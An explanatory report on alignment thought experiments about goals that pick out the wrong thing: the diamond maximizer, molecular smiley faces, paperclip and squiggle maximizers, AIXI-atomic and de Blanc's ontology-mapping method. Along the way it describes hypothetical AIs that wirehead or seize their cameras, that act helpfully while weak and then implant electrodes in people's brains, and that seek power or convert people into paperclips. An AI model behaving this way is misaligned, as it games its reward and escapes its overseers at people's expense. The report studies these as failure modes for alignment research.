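# Diamond Maximizers, Molecular Smiley Faces and Other Thought Experiments About Goals That Pick Out the Wrong Thing

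## Which thought experiments are these, and what goes wrong in each?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial agents that do what people intend. One family of thought experiments in the field concerns goals that pick out the wrong thing. The agent in these stories reasons well and its goal is consistent, but the goal refers to something other than what the designers had in mind.

One of the two standard cases is the diamond maximizer, an agent that programmers build to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent then learns more physics, and its new model of the world no longer treats atoms as basic, so it has no obvious way to apply the definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Diamond maximizer* (2015), chose diamond because it is easy to define precisely, but still found the goal hard to specify.

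In the smiley-face case, an AI learns from examples to recognise human smiles, and its designers give it the goal of increasing them. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces, which fit the pattern it learned but involve no happiness. Yudkowsky defended this prediction in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* against Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist whose proposal had prompted it.

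### Goals, concepts and what they cover

Both stories involve an agent with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as it can. A school's summer reading prize uses something like this when it scores each pupil by the number of books read and rewards the highest score. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. A pupil following this rule would choose an even chance of finishing ten books or none over finishing four for certain, because half of ten is five. Only the score affects the choice, so it makes no difference whether the pupil understood or enjoyed the books.

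The agent needs a *world model* to estimate those probabilities. This is its internal account of what exists and how it behaves, which many authors call an ontology. A delivery driver's world model includes streets, junctions and the hours when the ring road jams. Often only the details change, as when a street closes, but sometimes the kinds of thing in the model change too. Doctors once explained fevers by an imbalance of the bodily humours. After medicine abandoned humours, the instruction "rebalance the patient's humours" no longer described anything a doctor could do.

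The *goal concept* is the concept used to state a goal, such as "book" in the reading prize or "diamond" and "smile" in the thought experiments. Its *extension* is everything the concept covers, whether or not its designer had it in mind. The teacher who wrote the prize rules was picturing novels, but the extension of "book" includes twelve-page picture books, so a pupil who reads forty of them in an afternoon has broken no rule. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what people want and usually goes with it. The school wants children who read well, but that is slow and awkward to measure, so it counts stamps on a library card.

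Programmers may write an agent's goal as an explicit definition or formula, called a *hand-specified goal*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why this is harder than it sounds. If a programmer wants an AI to promote happiness, its utility function has to give each possible world a number in proportion to the happiness in it, but no programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term. Defining happiness through other high-level concepts leaves the same problem, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and memory addresses.

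Happiness is obviously hard to specify as a goal, but the philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that even "maximize paperclips" is, because any goal that is a little abstract needs more fine detail than programmers could supply in advance. Scanning a sample clip and asking for more things like it doesn't help, because programmers would still have to specify which similarities count, such as its shape, its history or the specks of dust on its surface.

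With a *learned goal*, by contrast, training produces a tendency to pursue something, and nobody writes the goal down. A child whose teachers praise him each time they see him with a book may come to love reading or to love being seen with a book, and for a long time the two look alike. In Hibbard's proposal, training would set the boundary of the concept of happiness, and people would choose to make that concept the goal. A simple machine would learn from examples how happiness shows in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire what it had learned into a more powerful machine as its basic motive.

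### Five kinds of failure

The literature has no agreed way to classify what goes wrong in these thought experiments. The five categories used here, and their names, are original to this report.

A goal has a *lost referent* when its concept picks out nothing in the agent's new world model. This happens to the doctor with orders to rebalance humours and, on the face of it, to the diamond-maker whose physics has moved on from atoms. Petersen gives a simpler example, in which an AI has the goal of making paperclips out of phlebotinum, an invented substance, and comes to believe that phlebotinum doesn't exist. He thinks the AI would have to drop this goal, since goals and beliefs must cohere. That may be right for an agent that reasons towards coherence, the kind he argues for, but it doesn't follow for an agent that simply maximizes a number. If the number counts phlebotinum clips and the agent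 is certain that phlebotinum doesn't exist, every outcome scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. If it still assigns some small probability to phlebotinum existing, that possibility determines everything it does, since no other possibility can add to the score.

A concept with a *wrong boundary* does pick something out, but it covers things that its designers never meant to include. Petersen asks whether staples or C-clamps count as paperclips, and whether clips in a computer simulation do, or clips only 20 nanometres long, which could never hold a sheet of paper. The answers matter far more to an agent that makes as many clips as it can than to a person buying stationery, because the agent gets the highest total by making the smallest and flimsiest object that still counts. A 20-nanometre clip is about one and a half million times shorter than a three-centimetre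 desk clip, so the metal in one desk clip would make some three billion billion tiny clips of the same proportions.

The boundary also affects how dangerous the agent is. If an object counts as a paperclip only when it has some real chance of clipping paper, the agent has to leave paper in the world and people to use it. Petersen judges such a maximizer "considerably less threatening".

With an *unwanted instance*, by contrast, the boundary is right, but the easiest way to satisfy the goal is one that nobody wants. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on such failures, traces the idea to stories about genies and King Midas, whose gold was real. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) adds the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows orders so literally that it polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

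Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", and his best-known example starts from the goal of making people smile. The designers imagine an AI that tells good jokes. The AI instead paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles, which is quicker and more reliable than telling jokes. The philosopher John Danaher continues the example in his summary of Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The designers forbid direct interference with the facial muscles, so the AI constantly stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the designers instead ask it to make people happy, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains.

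Bostrom tells the electrode story more fully in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, where the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first the AI can do this only in roughly the intended way, by answering questions helpfully, being delightful company and making money. As its abilities grow, its performance improves, and everyone has reason to be pleased until it works out that electrodes would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. Its earlier conduct would have given the sponsor no warning, because the AI had the same goal throughout and only gained more ways to achieve it.

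One could argue that a frozen face is not smiling, or that a man with a wire in his brain is not happy, which would make these cases of wrong boundaries. A rough test is to imagine what the designers would complain about on seeing the result. "That isn't a smile" suggests that the boundary is wrong, while "That's a smile, but I never wanted one got like that" suggests that the problem is the instance. For the electrodes, the answer depends on what one takes happiness to be, and anyone who equates it with pleasure has little ground for denying that the sponsor is happy.

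Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine whose goal is to maximize pleasure, which some neuroscientists describe as a "gloss" that certain small regions of the brain add to a sensation. The machine could restructure human brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, carries as much gloss as possible. This is pleasure by the best definition Muehlhauser and Helm could find, yet people recoil from it. The two conclude that pleasure is not the only thing people value.

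Sometimes the goal attaches to a sign of what people want, such as a camera image of it, instead of the thing itself. I call this the *sign taken for the thing*. In Petersen's example, an AI gets its reward when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and it may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips. An AI could also bypass the camera by seizing its own reward circuit and holding the signal at its maximum, which AI researchers call wireheading. Petersen suggests that rewards from several senses at once would be harder to fool, and he sees a rough precedent in evolution, which got animals to reproduce by rewarding eating, mating and much else. He concedes in a footnote that this would probably do little to stop a system able to redesign itself, which could still wirehead by short-circuiting the reward internally.

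The last type is the *substitute goal*, where training installs a different goal that produced the same behaviour during training. The child who learned to love being seen with a book is an everyday case. The example in the AI literature is the paperclip maximizer, though only one of the story's two versions belongs here.

In the best-known version, which Petersen retells from Bostrom, a paperclip company happens to be the first to build a true artificial intelligence. The machine then turns every available resource, including people, into paperclips. The company got the paperclips it asked for, but with consequences it would never have agreed to, so this case is much closer to an unwanted instance than to a swapped goal.

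The discussion forum LessWrong now lists the story as *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. According to a historical note in that entry, Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant a different scenario, in which humans gave the AI some other goal and its internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary from a human point of view. The new name fits that reading, since a squiggle is a molecular shape, something like a paperclip, that no one asked for. Squiggles are tiny because, if each one adds a point, an agent gets the most points by making each as small as it can be while still counting.

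The note uses two terms common in the field. In an *outer alignment* failure, people give the AI the wrong goal, and in an *inner alignment* failure, the AI ends up with a different goal from the one they gave it.

This is fairly thin evidence of what the story originally meant, because it is a second-hand report of what an author said afterwards, and even the authorship is unsettled. LessWrong credits Yudkowsky, on a mailing list for futurists, while Petersen credits Bostrom, in the 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rest of the LessWrong entry still fits the older reading, since its remedy is to program an AI with human values or with the ability to infer them. But the two versions are easy to tell apart, whoever came first. The company's machine carries out a hand-specified goal to the letter, while the squiggle-maker has a learned goal that nobody chose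 and that more careful instructions would not obviously have changed.

### Three failures in one story

The smiley-face case contains three of the five kinds. A smile is a sign of happiness, so an AI that sets out to increase smiles is aiming at evidence of happiness rather than happiness itself, even while every smile is on the face of a living, contented person. The tiny molecular faces also count as smiles because the AI has drawn the boundary of "smile" badly, and no example in its training had ruled that boundary out.

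Yudkowsky next supposes that the designers have a perfect boundary, one that covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard himself would call smiles, and argues that the AI would still go wrong. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is strong enough, Yudkowsky writes, it would tear off a person's face, fix it in a smile with wires and make copies of it. The copies would be human faces with human smiles, which fit the boundary even though nobody wants them.

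Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. Even if a designer defined the boundary of "smile" perfectly, the AI would still pursue smiles and ignore happiness. If the designer somehow made happiness itself the goal, the AI would no longer be pursuing a sign of it, but it might still do what Bostrom describes and implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of people's brains.

The sources often don't separate the kinds. Petersen gives the molecular faces and the paralysed faces in a footnote as two examples of perverse instantiation, and treats his own questions about staples and nanoscale clips as the same worry. The sources classify wireheading even less consistently. *Superintelligence 12* lists it under perverse instantiation, whereas Danaher discusses it under "infrastructure profusion", Bostrom's name for an AI that converts large parts of the reachable universe into equipment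 for some modest-looking goal. (Infrastructure profusion is not among the five kinds, because it concerns how much an agent consumes for its goal, not what the goal refers to.) Muehlhauser and Helm use a single property, "literalness", to cover nearly all of these cases.

Lumping these cases together does little harm when the aim is to warn that a harmless-sounding goal can end in disaster, because any of them illustrates that. The differences matter when someone proposes a remedy. Better training examples for "smile" might keep out the molecular faces but would do nothing about the electrodes. A second camera may expose the photograph of paperclips but doesn't help an agent looking for phlebotinum.

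## Why is it hard to specify "make diamonds" even with unlimited computing power?

Using diamond as the goal let Yudkowsky set aside the complexity of human values. His definition counts any nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom, however many neutrons it has, and counts the atom as diamond for as long as shared electrons bind it to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's utility is the total time that all carbon atoms spend as diamond over the history of the universe, measured by a clock moving with each atom. Ten atoms that stay in a diamond for a century therefore score the same as a thousand that stay for a year.

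Even this definition seems to have taken two attempts. A reader, Malcolm Ocean, quoted it in a comment with "three" where the page now has "four", and asked whether it should be four. Each carbon atom in graphite bonds to three others, so an agent given the earlier wording could have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

Yudkowsky's problem is to write a program that would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could, given a large enough computer. It doesn't matter that nobody could build the computer, because if people can't write the program even with unlimited computing power, faster hardware won't help. *Embedded Agency (2019)*, an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, defends this approach with an imagined argument. A programmer complains that nobody could ever run a theorist's model, and the theorist answers that the model is meant to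 explain something that will also matter for programs people can run.

Yudkowsky then simplifies the problem further by putting the computer outside the physics of the universe, where nothing can damage or alter it. An ordinary computer is a physical object, so an agent running on one has to reason about itself, the successors it might build and what happens if an anvil falls on its processor. The simplified version also leaves out other agents that can predict what this one will do, which it would otherwise have to allow for. Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that the main difficulty left is *ontology identification*, which means tying a goal to the right things in a world model that the programmers haven't seen in advance.

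### Diamonds inside an arbitrary program

The starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics textbook, which doesn't exist but which students have to understand before they can handle less ideal objects.

AIXI alternates between taking actions and receiving percepts. A percept consists of an observation, such as a picture from a webcam, and a reward, which is a number. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that take its actions as input and predict its percepts. Before it has seen anything, it gives more weight to shorter programs. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 110-bit program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a 100-bit one. The weight then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts AIXI's percepts.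 AIXI chooses actions that maximize expected utility, with these weights as the probabilities and total reward as the utility.

*From AGI to ASI (2026)* explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Other agents can still earn more in some environments. No computer could run AIXI, but its variant AIXI-tl makes the calculation finite, though still vast, by considering only programs shorter than some length *l* that finish within some time *t*.

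Replacing the reward with a count of diamonds doesn't work. *Ontology identification problem* explains why on Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky published his alignment articles. Each hypothesis is a program, and people can interpret only its output. The output's format is known because it has to match the stream of bits from the webcam, but the program's internal workings can take any form. One program might simulate every atom in the solar system, but nobody would know how it stores them. Another program with equally good predictions might not store atoms at all.

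Harbour tide tables pose a similar puzzle. An office could calculate them from the motions of the Moon and Sun, or extrapolate them from a century of measured high waters. The two methods could produce tables that agree to the minute, but the second would use only records of past high waters, with nothing in its calculations that represents the Moon.

Yudkowsky's own example is more extreme. The program that best predicts AIXI's percepts might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has a reason to predict AIXI's next input. To count real diamonds with this program, the utility function would have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and identify its concept of diamond. Even then, the count would succeed only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was in AIXI's world. Nobody knows how to write a function that could do this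 for every program.

### Pictures of diamonds

AIXI can maximize anything calculable from its inputs, so the engineer could reward it for seeing diamonds through its webcam. AIXI would then do whatever most reliably produced pictures of diamonds. In Yudkowsky's example, it builds another agent in the outside world, which seizes the webcam and shows AIXI those pictures. As in the photograph-of-paperclips failure, the goal is attached to a sign of diamond rather than to diamond itself. A later version of the puzzle, about a diamond in a guarded vault, raises the same worry about trained networks.

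Hutter and Cole Wyeth have since extended AIXI to maximize almost any utility function instead of a sum of rewards (*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The function must meet a continuity condition, which guarantees that a best plan exists. They did this partly for safety. They think a reward-maximizing AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards its creators gave it, so they want a design that lets people specify the goal.

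In their version, though, the utility function still takes a history of actions and percepts as its input, so a world full of diamonds and a world with one convincing video of diamonds would get the same score if they produced the same history. One could instead define the utility of a history as the amount of diamond one should expect in the world, given that history. This would be an improvement, because a history in which the agent has tampered with its webcam is poor evidence of diamonds. But to calculate that expectation, the agent would have to count the diamonds in each hypothesis, and each hypothesis is just an arbitrary program.

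Another line of work tries to put AIXI inside the world it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the original agent to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without ever thinking that the game is simulating him. They review several attempts to fix this and are most positive about "reflective AIXI", whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. These changes help an agent reason about itself, but they don't provide a way to identify diamond in a program, so they would leave this problem unsolved.

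### An agent that believes only in atoms

A technical tutorial on *ontology identification* gives two reasons why it is hard to write a rule for counting diamonds. The first is that programmers can't read the agent's world model. They might show the agent graphite, carbon nanotubes and a diamond, and note which parts of the model become active, but they would have to start again if the agent reorganised its model to save computing time. The second is that programmers may not know what the world is ultimately made of. They can define carbon in terms of protons, and protons in terms of quarks, but nobody can rule out something more basic than quarks.

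The tutorial concentrates on the second reason, because it is easier to state formally, and assumes that the programmers can read the model. These programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, roughly the state of physics in 1910. Every hypothesis their agent can consider is a simulated universe of classical atoms, with up to 10^100 particles spread over as much as 10^50 light-years. All the simulations represent each atom as an entry with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it has bonded with. The utility function measures diamond by counting the type 6 entries whose lists contain exactly four other type 6 entries. Yudkowsky calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

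He has to make two more assumptions to get it running. First, he assumes that the programmers have patched the rules of classical physics to match every observation made so far, since those rules were already known to fail in some cases, such as predicting that a hot object should give off unlimited energy as ultraviolet light. Second, because nothing in a universe of atoms shows where the agent is, he assumes that each simulated universe contains exactly one hypercomputer, and that the agent has a fixed rule for turning simulated light on its webcam into predicted data.

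From there, AIXI-atomic works like AIXI. It weights the universes by simplicity, adjusts the weights as percepts come in, and takes the action that leads to the most expected diamond up to some point in the future. If our universe really consisted of classical atoms, AIXI-atomic would plausibly be a diamond maximizer.

But atoms in our universe have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, as experiments would eventually show. A sensible person who wanted diamonds would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Yudkowsky calls this step *utility rebinding*, and when he wrote the page nobody had proposed a formula for it. AIXI-atomic can't take this step because it can only consider universes without nuclei.

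The agent still has to explain the results of quantum experiments, and it can do so with a universe of classical atoms that contains an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms. The computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. This hypothesis is better than a classical universe without the computer, even though it looks absurd, because without the computer every experimental result would be a separate coincidence. Suppose that the computer takes a million bits to describe, and that each result takes one more bit to write in as a coincidence than to predict from quantum laws. After a million results, the two explanations are equally likely. After another twenty, the computer is about a million times likelier, since each extra bit halves an explanation's weight.

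AIXI-atomic then tries to make as much diamond as possible in the universe outside that imaginary computer. To this agent, our whole world, including every diamond, is a pattern in the computer's memory and contains no type 6 objects. Yudkowsky says that "it is not obvious" how such an agent would behave. All its evidence comes from inside the simulation, so it can only guess how its movements might affect the atoms outside. It would have no reason to make diamonds in our world unless doing so happened to produce more diamond outside the simulation.

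The goal can fail to refer to real diamond even when the agent's world model still contains carbon and diamond, because the model places them somewhere that doesn't exist.

AIXI-atomic could still be an excellent predictor. *Embedded Agency* uses the term *realizability* for the assumption that the true world is among an agent's hypotheses. Even when it isn't, an agent that updates its weights by Bayes' rule never does much worse at prediction than its best hypothesis. If that hypothesis began with a weight of one in a million, the agent's total shortfall over all time is at most the logarithm of a million, about 20 bits. But nothing guarantees that the agent will be right about quantities it doesn't observe directly, such as the number of diamonds. AIXI-atomic might predict its webcam images almost perfectly while its diamond count had nothing to do with ours.

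### One chance in a billion

Letting the agent consider quantum universes would not fix the problem. The agent might correctly conclude that it almost certainly lives in one, but its utility function would still search for type 6 objects. It would find none in a quantum universe, so it would return 0 whatever the agent did there.

This agent behaves exactly like AIXI-atomic. Take *Q* as the probability of all the quantum universes together and *c* as the constant utility that they receive. The expected utility of an action is then

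*Q* × *c* + Σ (probability of each atomic universe) × (diamonds the action leads to in that universe)

The first part is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Leaving out the quantum universes removes that part and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one. Multiplying every total by the same factor doesn't change which is largest, so the two agents always choose the same action.

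In an example with invented numbers, an agent can either build a diamond factory or move its robot arm in some odd pattern. In the quantum universe, the factory would make an immense number of diamonds and the pattern would make none, but the utility function scores both at 0. In the atomic universe with the giant computer, the agent estimates that, by some accident of wiring, the factory would lead to 1,000 diamond-bonded atoms outside the computer and the pattern to 2,000.

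| Hypothesis | Probability | Build the factory | Move the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum universe | 0.999999999 | 0 | 0 |
| Atomic universe with a giant computer | 0.000000001 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected utility | | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |

The agent moves its arm. It would do so even if the second hypothesis had one chance in a billion billion of being true, because both totals would shrink by the same factor. It would also do so if moving the arm destroyed every diamond on Earth.

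People usually ignore a one-in-a-billion possibility because the likelier possibilities also matter to them. This agent's choices make no difference to its utility in the likelier possibility, a quantum universe, because its utility function can't count any carbon atoms there. If it could count even one, putting that atom into a diamond would add almost 1 to an action's total, about a million times the gap between the two totals in the table. The phlebotinum clips in the previous section worked the same way.

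### Models at several levels

Yudkowsky describes several steps in this construction as unrealistic. He grants that programmers today know about quantum mechanics, so a diamond maximizer built now might not fail because of this particular discovery. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental. He wants designs that don't depend on the programmers knowing the final physics or, if that isn't possible, a prominent warning that the design does.

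AIXI-atomic departs further from reality by modeling everything atom by atom, which no agent with a limited computer could do. Arbital calls the alternative a *multi-level map*, a world model that covers the same things at several levels of detail. An agent with such a map would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry, and nuclei when building a reactor.

This kind of agent would run into trouble long before it discovered any new physics. It would keep finding more efficient ways to store what it knew, and each time the place where it kept "diamond" might change. A goal that pointed to the old place could then refer to something else, just as a spreadsheet formula that adds up column F will keep doing so after a colleague rearranges the sheet and puts phone numbers there.

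However, Yudkowsky considers this one of the problems more likely to be averted in practice. If an AI doesn't rewrite itself and its way of storing knowledge stays fixed, the programmers only need to find its representation of diamond once. They might also cope if changes came slowly enough for them to check each one.

Multi-level maps might help. Suppose the agent has a high-level concept of diamond as hard, sparkly stuff, linked to a lower-level description in terms of carbon atoms. When the agent discovers nuclei, it could revise the lower-level description and keep the high-level concept. A goal attached to that concept might then survive, though awkward cases would remain, such as whether carbon-14 counts. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point about people, who can keep their values through revolutions in physics because everything they value belongs to high-level models. It adds in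 a footnote that it would also be good to explain what happens to values when the high level itself changes.

According to Yudkowsky, as of 2015 nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with multi-level maps, even with infinite computing power. Standard probability works within one model at a time. A limited agent needs several models, which don't line up exactly and may contradict each other, and some way to decide when the coarse one is no longer good enough. Yudkowsky thought even a two-level version would be major progress. The agent would start with a spread of possible two-level maps and narrow them down by evidence, instead of relying on one drawn by hand, and it would fill in the lower level only where it needed the detail.

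Researchers have since worked on parts of this problem. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines several exact ways a coarse causal model can correspond to a detailed one. It leaves approximate correspondence, which covers most real cases, to later work. Because the usual diagrams of cause and effect work best when all the variables are at the same level of detail, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative. It can also represent relations that hold with certainty, as when the state of the parts determines the state of the whole.

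Other work is about where an agent's concepts come from and whether they carry over to another agent. *Natural Latents (2025)* considers two agents that make the same predictions with different internal concepts, and gives conditions that guarantee one agent's concepts translate into the other's. *Condensation* introduces a wider readership to Sam Eisenstat's theory of concept formation, which concerns how an agent should come up with hidden variables. These results are about how concepts and levels relate, so a designer would still have to add a rule for what happens to the goal when the concepts or levels change.

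### Making "diamond" findable

Yudkowsky suggested changing the language in which the agent states its hypotheses, and he calls the result a *transparent prior*. AIXI accepts any program that predicts its percepts, so nobody can read its hypotheses. A designer could instead require every hypothesis to describe objects, what causes what, and which things resemble which. If the language is rich enough, the simplest good explanation of the world should already contain a category for diamond, perhaps Category #803,844 on a list that the programmers know how to read.

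The restriction needn't make the agent worse at explaining what it sees, because a causal language can be general enough to imitate any program. But this generality means that if the world is awkward to describe in causal terms, the simplest hypothesis may be a causal model of a computer running some other program, and that program may be unreadable. Much the same thing happened to AIXI-atomic, whose language was easy to read but had no simple way to describe the real world. So the suggestion works only if the language suits our universe, and the designers have to choose the language before they know whether it does.

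Even with a good language, someone still has to pick the right category off the list. The programmers could write a program that searches by structure for a thing made of six of one kind of particle, six of a second and six of a third, joined to four things like itself. They could run it again whenever the model changed, whatever number the category had. But they would have to guess correctly how the model was likely to describe carbon.

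They could also define diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but a picture has many causes, including the light that reached the lens, the stone, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. The tutorial on *ontology identification* leaves open which set of labelled pictures would distinguish the stone from every other sparkly white thing.

A third option is for the agent to ask its programmers when it is unsure. That would probably be wise in any case, but the agent then also has to find "programmer" in its model. An agent that had learned to recognise programmers as things made of carbon atoms could become unable to identify either programmers or diamonds if its model of physics changed.

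Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital that the whole difficulty comes from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define, he argued, that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a fixed model of the world, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real goals. An agent that had learned what "programmer" meant from its perceptions could presumably relearn it the same way under a new theory of physics. He reported that Bostrom had independently made much the same response.

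This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic as a forecast, since nobody is likely to build an agent with a hand-written list of atom types. It is weaker against the argument about arbitrary programs, and Christiano himself thought there was some real problem in getting agents to care about the outside world. The webcam case illustrates that problem better. An agent that learns its goal from its perceptions still has to end up caring about whatever causes them, and a better theory of physics wouldn't make it do so.

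## Can a goal be carried over from an old picture of the world to a new one?

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gave a method for restating a goal in a new world model, though only for very small worlds. In 2015, Yudkowsky still called rebinding an open problem.

De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argues that a programmer can assign utilities by hand only in a world model she understands, usually one she designed. He adds that an agent that can never replace its world model won't be very powerful. He therefore wants the programmer to write the goal once, in a simple model, and have a fixed procedure translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. Ideally, the translation would be complete before anyone switched the agent on.

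De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and a quantum model may not include atoms. He considers defining the goal through the agent's percepts, as in AIXI, because percepts stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the agent's builders want.

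### Matching two small worlds

The method works on *finite state models*, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of states that the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance), and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the new state. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, with one column per current state. A single matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state.

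Suppose the agent has an old model, marked 0, and a better new one, marked 1. Its utility function *U* gives a number to each old state. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over the old states, so it can express that a new state is half like one old state and half like another. The new utility function is *U* composed with φ:

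value of new state *j* = Σ over old states *i* of φ(*i*, *j*) × *U*(*i*)

If a new state is half like an old state worth 10 and half like one worth 0, it is worth 5.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the new model is the old one with different labels, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should be nearly such a matching. To make "nearly" precise, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which needn't be an exact inverse of φ.

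He then checks how well each model can stand in for the other. He translates a new state into the old model with φ, uses the old model to predict the effect of action *x*, and translates the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations.

To measure closeness he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), the average number of extra bits it costs to describe outcomes that really follow distribution *P* with a code designed for distribution *Q*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

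Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

The paper's formula has an extra factor in each of the two *A* terms that doesn't fit the matrix dimensions, so the version here follows de Blanc's description in words.

### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells. The agent can step left or right, but stays where it is if it steps towards an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

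Most people would say the agent should now stand at the new right end. De Blanc grants that someone might, at a stretch, prefer the cell just before it, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. He finds any other answer counterintuitive.

His program searched for φ by hill climbing, which means starting from random numbers and keeping small changes that reduce the total. The search can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, and it found several of these. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

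| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The match isn't perfect. A step right from new cell 1 leads to new cell 2, but predicting that step through the old model gives new cell 2 a probability of 0.715, new cell 3 a probability of 0.270 and new cell 1 the small remainder. That column alone adds log₂(1/0.715), or about half a bit, to the total.

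De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is less true of the new middle cell, because the four-cell model has no separate state for a fifth cell. The middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise mostly as one of its neighbours.

When the goal is to stand in one particular old cell, that cell's row in the table gives the translated utilities. The row for old cell 4 gives the right end 1 and everything else 0, so the original goal carries over cleanly. The right end is easy to find because the agent gets a different observation there in both models.

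De Blanc doesn't consider any other goal, so this report adds its own example using his φ. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third cell. The third row of φ gives the five new cells values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the new fourth cell is the best place to be and the new third cell is worth about half as much.

Whether this is right depends on why the designers wanted the agent in the third cell. If they wanted it at a power socket two steps from the left-hand door, it should go to the new third cell. If they wanted it at a window one step from the right-hand end, it should go to the new fourth cell. Both sets of designers would have written the same utility function, because the two descriptions pick out the same place in a four-cell corridor. The method picks between them by comparing only the structure of the two models, meaning how the cells are connected and what can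 be seen from them, and this doesn't show whether the designers cared about the socket or the window.

The partial score for the middle cell also changes what the agent does. The agent has to keep moving except at the ends of the corridor. If its score is added up over time, its best plan is to step back and forth between new cells 3 and 4, for an average of about 0.75 per step. It could have averaged only 0.5 in the old corridor, so by its own measure it has gained from finding out that its old picture was wrong.

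De Blanc says he aims only to open the subject. He describes the method as ad hoc, applicable only to one class of models, and too computationally demanding for large ones. A world of 300 switches, each on or off, has about 10⁹⁰ states, and φ would need a column for each. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or if the model is continuous. He also suggests a different approach, in which the programmer writes a single model, gives utilities for only some of its states, and lets the agent generalise to the rest.

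### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The diamond maximizer faces the same kind of choice as the agent in the corridor. Before it learned about neutrons, it knew of one kind of carbon atom. Now it knows of several, including carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond counts any nucleus with six protons, but an agent whose goal mentions only the old, indivisible atoms has no rule for whether carbon-14 counts. He thinks nobody could guess what considerations the agent would use to decide without knowing more about the agent.

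De Blanc's method would probably count carbon-14 as carbon, because a lump of it behaves so much like carbon in the old model. The difference is that half of any quantity of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, and the old model has no such process. Physics can't determine how much that difference should matter to a lover of diamonds.

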